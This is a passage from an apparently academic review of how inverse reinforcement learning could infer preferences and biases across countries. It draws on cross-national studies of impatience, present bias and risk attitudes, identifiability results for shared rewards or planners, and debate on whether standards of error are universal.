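Comparisons between studies give an observer some confidence about which countries are more patient, but not about which have more present bias. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) compared national averages from six international studies. Patience in a 53-country survey correlated at 0.63 with patience in a separate 76-country survey by Falk and colleagues (2018), across the 40 countries they shared. The present-bias factor b correlated at −0.11 between two studies, but they shared only seven countries,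 so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

### How much a country reveals about its people

Nationality matters less than the range from Japan to Argentina suggests. If scores within each country follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Argentine is more impatient than a randomly chosen Japanese person about nine times out of ten, but these are the two extreme countries, and most national distributions overlap heavily. According to Ruggeri and colleagues, differences between countries account for no more than 20% of the variation in impatience scores and between 2% and 8% of the variation in the individual inconsistencies. L'Haridon and Vieider also found more variation within countries than between them, though the proportions differed widely between constants.

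Differences between countries can still be worth modelling when they account for only a small share of the variation. If that share is s, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error of a guess about them by a fraction 1 − √(1 − s). By the formula for partial pooling, a country's own average becomes as accurate as the worldwide average with a sample of (1 − s)/s people.

| What the researchers measured | Share between countries | Reduction in error about one person | People needed for a separate country average |
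|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to probability, loss aversion, random error | about 30% | 16% | 3 |
| Impatience score | at most 20% | at most 11% | at least 4 |
| Pessimism about gains | 13.3% | 7% | 7 |
| Present bias | 8% | 4% | 12 |
| Optimism about losses | 6.4% | 3% | 15 |
| Magnitude effect | 2% | 1% | 49 |

The last column is calculated assuming random samples and an exact measurement of each person, so real studies need more people. But 50 or 100 people per country would usually be enough for a national average to improve on a worldwide one.

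The amount of random error in people's choices is one of the traits that vary most between countries. This is a problem for plain Boltzmann rationality with the same β for everyone, which assumes that people in every country choose equally consistently.

Other group labels do not obviously work better than nationality. L'Haridon and Vieider recorded each student's gender, age, height, grades and subject of study, but these explained very little of the variation that remained after accounting for country. Patterns between countries can also reverse within them. Students in poor countries took more risks than students in rich ones, although earlier studies found that richer people within a country usually take more risks. An observer who applied the international pattern to income groups within a country would get the direction wrong.

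### Translation, students and stakes

A difference between two countries may come from the test rather than the people. Ruggeri and colleagues had their survey on delayed payments translated and back-translated, and local collaborators checked the wording. But questions about lotteries and delayed payments still require people to read percentages, sums and dates. The symbols in the learning task need much less explanation, which may partly explain why Anlló and colleagues found such similar results with them.

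Misunderstanding the questions can look like a bias. Students who lose track of the probabilities and choose a sure amount near the middle of the list will seem to treat likely and unlikely prizes alike. L'Haridon and Vieider found lower sensitivity to probability and more random error both in poor countries and among students with low grades. Their model estimates random error separately, but it cannot fully correct for a misunderstanding that always pushes answers towards the middle. Some of the variation in sensitivity may therefore reflect differences in familiarity with this kind of question.

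Unrepresentative samples could also distort these comparisons. L'Haridon and Vieider tested only students, and almost all the participants of Anlló and colleagues had been to university. Students in a poor country may come from unusually rich families, so comparing students across countries could misrepresent the wider populations. L'Haridon and Vieider cite a check in Ethiopia, the poorest country in their study, where a representative rural sample had similar attitudes to risk to the students. This supports using students to study risk attitudes in Ethiopia, but the check did not cover other biases. Ruggeri and colleagues reached a wider public through online discussions and local organisations, but their participants were still younger and better educated than average. They also discarded nearly half of the 25,877 original responses, many because people failed an attention check or answered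 too quickly.

How researchers recruit participants can matter as much as where those participants live. In the replication of prospect theory, Ruggeri and his co-authors recruited some participants directly and others through paid panels. All 13 comparisons replicated among those recruited directly, but two comparisons on the reflection effect failed among those from paid panels. Some countries had only one kind of participant, so the researchers could not easily separate the effects of recruitment and country.

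Researchers comparing countries also need to adjust the size of the payment. L'Haridon and Vieider offered sums with about the same purchasing power everywhere, and Anlló and colleagues based their bonuses on the price of a university lunch. Neither method makes the stakes exactly equal, since a sum that buys the same goods is a larger part of a poor student's budget. But larger stakes tend to make people more cautious, so this difference cannot easily explain why students in poor countries took more risks.

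The survey of 61 countries used hypothetical money, as did all the survey questions that Rieger and colleagues compared. Ruggeri and colleagues cite research finding that people's choices about delayed money are similar whether the money is hypothetical or real. A fair comparison between countries requires them to be equally similar in each country. People who distrust banks or the government, for example, might accept a promise of later payment when the money is hypothetical but not when it is real.

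National estimates can also go out of date. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that Italians tested during periods of great uncertainty had a stronger preference for guaranteed outcomes than people of similar age in the 19-country replication. A bias model fitted to a country in one year may therefore fit it badly a few years later.

### Which biases an observer could assume for everyone

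The evidence supports different treatment for different biases:

| Bias | Appears in every country tested | Equally strong | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context dependence in learned choices | Yes, in 11 | No clear differences, but small samples | Assume for everyone, with one strength for now |
| Distorted weighting of stated probabilities | Yes, in 30 | No | Share a two-constant form and fit the constants |
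| Loss aversion in stated gambles | Yes, in 30 | No | Share the form and fit the strength |
| Impatience | Yes, in 61 | No | Fit the discount rate |
| Present bias | Yes, in 61, but not in every person | Unclear | Allow for it, but set no national values |
| Reflection effect | No | No | Do not assume it |

Context dependence is the best candidate for a universal model, but researchers have not agreed on exactly how people rescale rewards, and the experiment used only a few simple prizes. An observer could reasonably expect people everywhere to overrate the best option in a poor set, but would not know by how much in a job search or a supermarket.

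Probability weighting, loss aversion and impatience differ enough between populations that one constant for everyone would be a poor choice. National averages are a reasonable starting point, which the observer can adjust for each person. Researchers first need to measure present bias better, using real payments and questions that very impatient people can answer in more than one way. They also need to compare probability weighting across countries when people learn the probabilities from experience, before an observer can use national values for those choices.

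None of the cross-country studies measured how many steps ahead people plan, whether they overestimate their control over events, or whether they foresee their own lapses, all of which matter in IRL. Shah et al. and Chan et al. simulated short-sighted and overconfident planners, and Evans et al. relied on the distinction between naive people, who don't foresee their lapses, and sophisticated people, who do. For these biases, an observer has no cross-country evidence to support either assuming one strength for everyone or using a separate strength for each population.

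## What variation between populations does to the assumptions

Populations differ in how steeply they discount the future and how much they fear losses, so an observer who studies several of them has to decide what they have in common. Let πᵢ be the policy of population i, pᵢ its planner and Rᵢ its reward function:

πᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ)

The observer sees only the policies. Two populations that behave differently may differ in their rewards, their planners, or both. Treating a population as a single decision-maker keeps the logic simple but ignores the variation among its members, which is usually larger than the variation between countries.

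Two hypothetical towns, Easton and Weston, can illustrate each possibility. People in Easton count a later reward at 0.9 of its value, and people in Weston count it at 0.6. Suppose that in both towns a night out is worth 3.5 in the evening and −5 the next morning, while staying in is worth 0. People then value a night out at 3.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −1 in Easton and 3.5 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.5 in Weston. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, they go out on 27% of evenings in Easton and 62% in Weston.

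### Same planner, different rewards

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Extending this assumption to populations means using one planner for all of them and a separate reward function for each, as Nouri and colleagues and Oliveira and colleagues did when they compared cultures. If the assumption is right, researchers would need much less data, because they could learn the planner in one country, from tasks with known rewards, and use it everywhere else.

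If the assumption is wrong, the observer mistakes differences in bias for differences in preference. Suppose the observer assumes a factor of 0.9 in both towns and knows that a night out costs 5 the next morning. To explain why people in Weston go out so often, the observer has to conclude that they value the evening at 5 rather than 3.5, because 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. A machine that used this estimate and gave the next morning its full weight would calculate a total of 0 instead of the true −1.5, and would have no reason to discourage going out.

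Behaviour alone will not reveal this error. The formula of Cao and colleagues shows that an observer who allows each population its own reward function can fit every population's behaviour perfectly with one Boltzmann planner, however much their biases differ, provided people take every action at least occasionally. Adding populations only adds to the ambiguity. With ten states and four actions, each new population adds 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent action probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves another ten numbers free.

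Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods also implicitly assume that people are myopic. In the example, such a method would infer the reward for going out directly from how often people go out, which gives −1 in Easton and 0.5 in Weston. The observer would conclude that people in Easton dislike the evening, although they enjoy it as much as people in Weston do and go out less only because they are thinking of the next morning.

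A shared planner is hard to defend for impatience and easiest to defend for a bias that looks much the same everywhere, such as the context dependence that Anlló and colleagues found in all 11 countries they studied.

### Same reward, different planners

If both towns want the same things and the observer knows both discount factors, the difference between the towns lets the observer work out values that neither town's behaviour could reveal alone. Let x be the value of the evening and y the value of the next morning. Easton's behaviour shows that x + 0.9y = −1. Many pairs of values satisfy this, including 3.5 and −5, −1 and 0, and −5.5 and 5. Weston's behaviour adds a second equation, x + 0.6y = 0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3y = −1.5, so y = −5 and x = 3.5.

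The result of Cao and colleagues on two discount factors generalises this. Their formula leaves one unknown value v(s) for each state in each group. If two groups share a reward function, the observer can set the two expressions for it equal, which, for a known amount of randomness λ, gives

λ log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = γ₁ Σ T(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s) − γ₂ Σ T(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

Every action in every state gives one such equation, but there are only two unknown values per state. With ten states and four actions, the observer has 40 equations for 20 unknowns. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward function, up to a constant. Observing two groups in sufficiently different, known environments can also determine the reward function up to a constant.

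The original condition on the environment is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. For two discount factors in one environment, the test works as follows:

1. For each action, write a table of transition probabilities, with a row for each starting state and a column for each destination.
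2. Subtract the table for each of the other actions from the table for one chosen action, and stack the results.
3. Find the rank of the stacked table, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows.

The observer can identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of states. In a world with two states, this condition is met if the person's choice of action in at least one state changes the probabilities of where they go next.

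#### Where the difference does not help

Some environments always fail this test. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does, data from any number of groups cannot identify the reward function. If everyone enjoys sunshine, that enjoyment adds the same amount to every option on a sunny day, so it changes nobody's choices, whatever their discount factor. This gap matters if a machine advises people on where to live, but not if the machine cannot affect the weather people experience. Inflation, climate and public safety are largely outside an individual's control, and they are among the things that differ most between populations.

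A machine may not need to identify the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which observing two groups is enough to find the best behaviour in a third environment, even if the reward function remains ambiguous. They show that the machine's task becomes easier if the reward function is a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Both results still require the groups to have the same rewards.

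The size of the difference also matters, because populations with nearly the same bias help very little. In the night-out example, y is the gap between the two towns' valuations divided by the gap between their discount factors. If sampling error shifts the first gap by 0.1, the estimate of y moves by 0.33 when the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, but by 5 when they are 0.9 and 0.88. Cao and colleagues note more generally that their equations can be too unstable to solve reliably with estimated policies.

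Behaviour can contradict the assumption that two populations share a reward function, but not the assumption that they share a planner. If the populations want different things, the 40 equations in 20 unknowns will usually have no solution. The observer then knows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not whether the rewards differ, the discount factors are mistaken, or people do not follow the Boltzmann choice model.

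Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify the reward function without a second population by watching one group approach a known deadline, because the future matters less as the deadline nears. The reward function must stay the same throughout, the observer must know what the final outcome is worth, and the available actions must be varied enough. The group must also plan for the deadline correctly, so the result would not apply to the procrastinators in earlier examples.

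#### Unknown discount factors

In practice, observers rarely know people's discount factors. In the example, wrong factors would fit the behaviour of both towns as well as the right ones do:

| Factor assumed for Easton | Factor assumed for Weston | Evening | Next morning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 0.6 (true) | 3.5 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 | −15 | −2.5 |
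| 0.6 | 0.9 | −4 | 5 | 1 |

If the observer mistakes the patient town for the impatient one, it infers that the evening is unpleasant and the next morning delightful, so a helpful machine would encourage people to go out. With any two discount factors that correctly rank the towns by patience, the machine would discourage going out.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this problem for several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. One example is intensive care, where doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. The paper assumes that rewards depend on the state but not the action. For any assumed set of discount factors, it derives conditions that determine whether exactly one reward function, up to a constant, fits all the experts or none does. It also shows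 that even a unique fit may not be the true reward function.

Additional experts should help, because each one adds an equation for every action in every state but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues tested this on three small simulated tasks, each with three experts. They tried about a million combinations of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, and found a reward function that fitted all three experts only when the discount factors were the true ones. When they removed one expert from the simplest task, they could fit a reward function to the other two with any pair of discount factors, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions performed badly on new tasks.

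In the three tasks, experts with different planning horizons identified both rewards and discount factors, but the work does not prove this in general. Rawat and Rust summarise it as showing that such experts identify both, while Yao and colleagues leave the question of when the reward function is identifiable to future work. The tests also used the experts' exact policies. With estimated policies, an observer has to accept approximate fits, so more combinations of rewards and discount factors will pass.

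The practical algorithms were less precise. A simple extension of a standard method could assign several experts the same discount factor, which removes the difference that was supposed to help, so Yao and colleagues had to require that the experts remain distinguishable. In one task, for experts who made no random errors, the improved method estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. The table suggests that the right order may be enough for good advice.

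This helps with whole populations only if they want the same things. Doctors in different hospitals probably all want their patients to recover. People in different countries are much less likely to attach the same value to a night out, a large family or an early retirement. The assumption of shared goals is safest in narrow tasks, where errors in the bias model also do the least harm.

### When both differ

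If populations differ in both their rewards and their planners, the impossibility theorem applies to each of them separately. The observer can explain Weston's behaviour with any reward function, and nothing they learn about Easton narrows the choice. Yao and colleagues leave to future work even the simpler case in which only rewards and discount factors vary.

The table uses counts to compare the three cases. It assumes ten states, four actions, a known environment and Boltzmann choice with a known amount of noise, so the discount factor is the only part of the planner that can be unknown.

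| What the observer assumes | Unknowns, 2 populations | Unknowns, 5 populations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, one known discount factor | 80 | 200 |
| Shared rewards, known discount factors | 40 | 40 |
| Shared rewards, unknown discount factors | 42 | 45 |
| Separate rewards, unknown discount factors | 82 | 205 |
| *Independent choice probabilities available* | *60* | *150* |

The number of unknowns falls below the amount of data only when rewards are shared. Even then, success is not certain, as the weather example and the two-expert test show. If the planner were learned and its form unrestricted, the number of unknowns in the last case would have no useful limit.

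When populations differ in both rewards and biases, the observer needs tasks with known rewards from every population. Games with known goals in Easton reveal how people in Easton plan, but the observer can't use them to infer how people in Weston plan without assuming that the two populations are alike. Partial pooling makes a weaker version of that assumption. It can reduce the number of tasks needed from each population, but the estimate for a population without any such tasks is just the average of the others.

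### One choice with three explanations

A choice about delayed money shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Offered 100 now or 120 in a year, people in group A take the 120 and people in group B take the 100. Suppose group A simply prefers the larger sum. At least three things could explain group B:

- **Present bias.** People in group B count anything that is not immediate at 0.8 of its value, so the 120 feels like 96.
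- **Distrust.** They believe that any delayed payment has an 80% chance of arriving, so the 120 is worth 96 on average.
- **Present need.** They are short of money this year, so money now is worth 1.25 times as much to them as money later. The 100 therefore counts as 125.

Present bias is part of the planner, and present need is part of the reward function. Distrust is a belief about the environment. If one payment in five fails to arrive in group B's country, the belief is accurate and there is no bias.

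The usual reversal test, which delays both payments by a year, does not help here, because all three explanations predict a change of mind:

| Explanation | 100 now or 120 in one year | 100 in one year or 120 in two |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 100 against 96: take 100 | 80 against 96: take 120 |
| Distrust | 100 against 96: take 100 | 80 against 96: take 120 |
| Present need | 125 against 120: take 100 | 100 against 120: take 120 |

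The present-bias figures of Ruggeri and colleagues could therefore include people who distrusted the payment or needed the money. The result also depends on the form of the distrust. If each year of delay cut the chance of payment by 20%, the later choice would be between expected payments of 80 and 76.8, and group B would take the smaller sum both times.

Each explanation implies a different kind of help. A machine serving people with present bias might offer them an account that locks their savings away, but the same account would harm people in present need. People who distrust the payer need either a guarantee or the money now.

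Other tests can separate the explanations. If a trusted third party holds the 120 and guarantees it, distrustful people should wait, while the others should still take the 100. If the researchers first cover group B's urgent expenses, people whose problem was need should wait. Researchers can also return a year after people have chosen the 120 over the 100 in the delayed version and let them change their minds. People with present bias will switch to the 100, while those whose need has passed will not. Distrustful people will probably switch too, unless they have come to trust the payer during the year. An observer who only collects records of choices cannot run these tests, because each one changes people's circumstances.

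### How economists choose between explanations

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from records of choices. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns an analyst would have to infer without prior assumptions: a discount factor, the rewards and people's beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten states and four actions, there are 431 unknowns, made up of one discount factor, 30 rewards (even after fixing one in each state) and 400 probabilities in people's beliefs. The policy supplies only 30 numbers to determine them. Most of the unknowns are beliefs, which IRL usually leaves out by assuming that people know their environment.

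Economists close this gap with a few standard restrictions:

- **A fixed form.** The analyst assumes that a formula with a small number of constants describes the rewards and beliefs.
- **Rational expectations.** People's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from records of what happened.
- **A known discount factor.** The analyst usually takes this from outside the data. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that choices can reveal it if people have rational expectations and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.
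- **An anchor action.** In every state, the analyst knows the reward for one action. This leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities.

An analyst can also do the reverse and treat the rewards as known to learn beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then use where the players aim to estimate how the players think each kind of serve affects their chances. This is the economists' counterpart to learning a planner from tasks with known rewards.

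These restrictions largely determine the answer for group B in advance. Suppose the records show that every delayed payment arrived. An analyst who assumes rational expectations then rules out distrust, even if people in group B are distrustful. If the analyst also assumes that money is worth the same at every date, only present bias remains, whereas assuming exponential discounting instead leaves only present need. Two economists with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions, one reporting a bias and the other a preference, and neither would see any sign of a mistake in the fit.

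Anchor actions raise a similar problem when an analyst compares populations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read novels in paid instalments, in which the anchor is to stop reading, an action whose reward the researchers set at 0. A study of work might use not working as the anchor, but being out of work is probably less unpleasant in a country with generous benefits or large, supportive families. If the analyst sets its reward at 0 everywhere, that difference will show up in the estimates of how much people like their jobs. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and that the model's predictions for new situations may fail as a result.

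Some predictions do not depend on the choice of explanation. All three accounts of group B imply that people will take the 120 if both payments are a year further away, so a bank that only wanted to forecast this choice would not need to know which account was right. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies classes of such predictions. A machine meant to help group B would need to know, because what would help them depends on the explanation.

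### A bias or a different environment

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a precise counterpart to the confusion between distrust and bias. It examines whether an AI system can tell from people's actions that they are biased. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown rate of success. The user learns by Bayes' rule, but from outcomes as they perceive them. Before each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

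A static bias distorts outcomes in a way that doesn't depend on what the user believes. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the user experiences a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, a user with u = 0.8 and v = 0 overlooks one success in five. If two options succeed 100% and 70% of the time, this user experiences success rates of 80% and 56%. An unbiased user whose options truly succeed at those lower rates would have the same experiences and, starting from the same beliefs, would produce every possible sequence of choices with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues conclude that no method based on actions alone can tell these two users apart better than a coin toss, however long the observer watches. The result relies on the observer not knowing the true success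 rates, since an observer who could measure them would know which of the two worlds the user lived in.

#### Revealing a bias by intervening

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs, works differently because it depends on what the user believes. In the model, the more confident users are that an option will succeed, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. With one choice of constants, a user who expects success 90% of the time recognizes at most 1% of failures. Such a user may keep choosing an inferior option indefinitely.

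An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence and moves on, while a user with confirmation bias hardly notices the failures and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough, a long enough run of failures makes the next choice as reliable a sign of the bias as the observer wants. In the main version of the proof, the observer also has to keep the user on the failing option during the run, but they give another version that never overrides the user's choices. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains an open question.

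A run of failures does not reveal a static bias if v = 0, because users with that bias perceive failures correctly and so respond as unbiased users do.

#### Populations in different conditions

Biechy and colleagues study individual users, so applying their result to populations is an inference, but the problem has the same structure. Suppose that people in group B act as if 80% of delayed payments arrive. They may live in a country where one payment in five fails, or in one where every payment arrives but they overlook a fifth of the arrivals, like the user with u = 0.8 and v = 0. Their choices would be the same in either case. An observer who assumes that groups A and B face the same conditions will find a bias in group B, while one who allows for local conditions may find none.

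For populations, the simplest remedy is to measure the conditions. Records of how often banks, employers and governments pay what they owe could distinguish accurate perception from the static bias without any experiment on people. A run of guaranteed payments, the opposite of the intervention in the proof, should also work. People with accurate perception would come to expect every payment to arrive, while people with the static bias would still experience a rate of 80%. A new deposit-insurance scheme might be a natural test of this kind.

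A test of this kind would need time, because people who have seen many payments fail have good reason to stay cautious for a while. If the observer measured their trust too early, this learned caution would look like a bias. This matters for comparisons between countries with very different histories of inflation or bank failure.

### Do cultures agree on what counts as a mistake?

Suppose all these tests indicate present bias in group B. The observer still has to decide whether taking the 100 is a mistake. A universalist would apply the same standard everywhere, so a mistake in one country would be a mistake in all of them, while a pluralist would judge each population by its own standards.

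Armstrong and Mindermann make a point that supports learning biases separately for each population. They say that any division of someone's behaviour into preferences and mistakes also contains information about whoever made the division, including their culture, their personality and how the question was put to them. A list of biases drawn up by American psychologists would then partly describe the psychologists themselves. Someone who assumes universal biases can reply that people often agree in their judgements of one another.

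#### Two standards of good judgement

Recent studies suggest that people in many places share two standards, one for being rational and one for being reasonable. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) asked 697 people in China how they would divide 100 units of money between themselves and another player. On average, participants said they would give 35. They expected a rational person to give 29 and a reasonable person to give 46. They described rational people as calm and logical, and reasonable people as kind and tolerant.

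In earlier work, North Americans and Pakistani bankers and street merchants had drawn much the same distinction. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020) reports the distinction across five widely spoken languages and in both rich and poor groups, and suggests that people who seem irrational may be trying to be reasonable instead.

Even with this agreement, what counts as a mistake depends on which standard an observer uses. The disagreement is more between two standards that most people hold than between cultures. The Chinese participants' own choice of 35 was about 6 too generous by the rational standard and 11 too low by the reasonable one. An observer whose planner maximises only a player's own money has adopted the rational standard, and must treat anything people give beyond it as an error. In the negotiation games that Nouri and colleagues studied, such an observer would treat fairness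 as a bias in every country.

#### How people think they should decide

*Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) also found preferences that ran in the same direction across populations but varied in strength. The study included 3,517 people in 12 countries, among them members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether a family should spend its money on an orchard or a herd of animals. They chose among following a gut feeling, thinking it through alone, taking friends' advice and following the most common advice of strangers.

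In every society studied, people most often preferred to decide for themselves and thought this was wisest. The preference was weaker in societies where people see themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. Someone who follows their family's advice against their own inclination could therefore seem weak-willed to an observer from one society and sensible to an observer from another. The finding also suggests that people anywhere may object to a machine that overrules their choices for their own good.

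Both studies concern general standards, not whether people in different countries consider a particular choice, such as taking 100 now, a mistake. Researchers could ask that question in the same surveys that measure present bias, and the answers would bear more directly on the dispute than any evidence now available.

#### The universalist and pluralist answers

The case for assuming universal biases is strongest for errors of logic and fact. *Adieu Bias* (2024) describes a short training session for French speakers on three standard reasoning problems, one of which tests for the conjunction fallacy, as the Linda puzzle does. After hearing explanations, most trained participants solved similar problems correctly, even in their first, intuitive answers. English speakers had done the same in earlier studies. People who adopt a correction once they understand it seem to accept that they were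 wrong. However, this evidence comes from Western samples and from problems with a provably correct answer.

The pluralist answer is stronger for patience, risk and fairness, where nobody can prove that one weighting is correct. One difficulty is that people within a culture disagree. If 60% of group B regard taking the 100 as a lapse and 40% regard it as common sense, a national standard will misjudge a large minority. The pluralist can instead judge each person by their own standard, but the observer then has to learn that standard from what the person says and does, which again requires a model of their errors.

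The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid part of this dispute. Their criterion counts one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Someone with present bias prefers 120 in two years to 100 in one, but takes the 100 when the year is up. Because these choices conflict, the criterion ranks neither option above the other, so a machine can't use it to choose between them in the cases where the machine was supposed to correct a bias. The analyst can restore a ranking by discarding some choices, such as those people made under a misunderstanding, but deciding which to discard also requires a normative assumption.

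A mixed approach fits the evidence better than either answer alone. An observer can reasonably treat false beliefs about facts as mistakes in every population, since people who wrongly expect a payment to fail would presumably want to know that it will arrive. The observer could let people decide for themselves whether the weight they give to the present is a mistake, for instance by offering everyone in group B an account that locks money away for a year. Those who sign up indicate that they regard taking the money early as a lapse. Those who decline are harder to interpret, because they may be content to take the 100, need the money, distrust the bank, or naively expect to be more patient next year.
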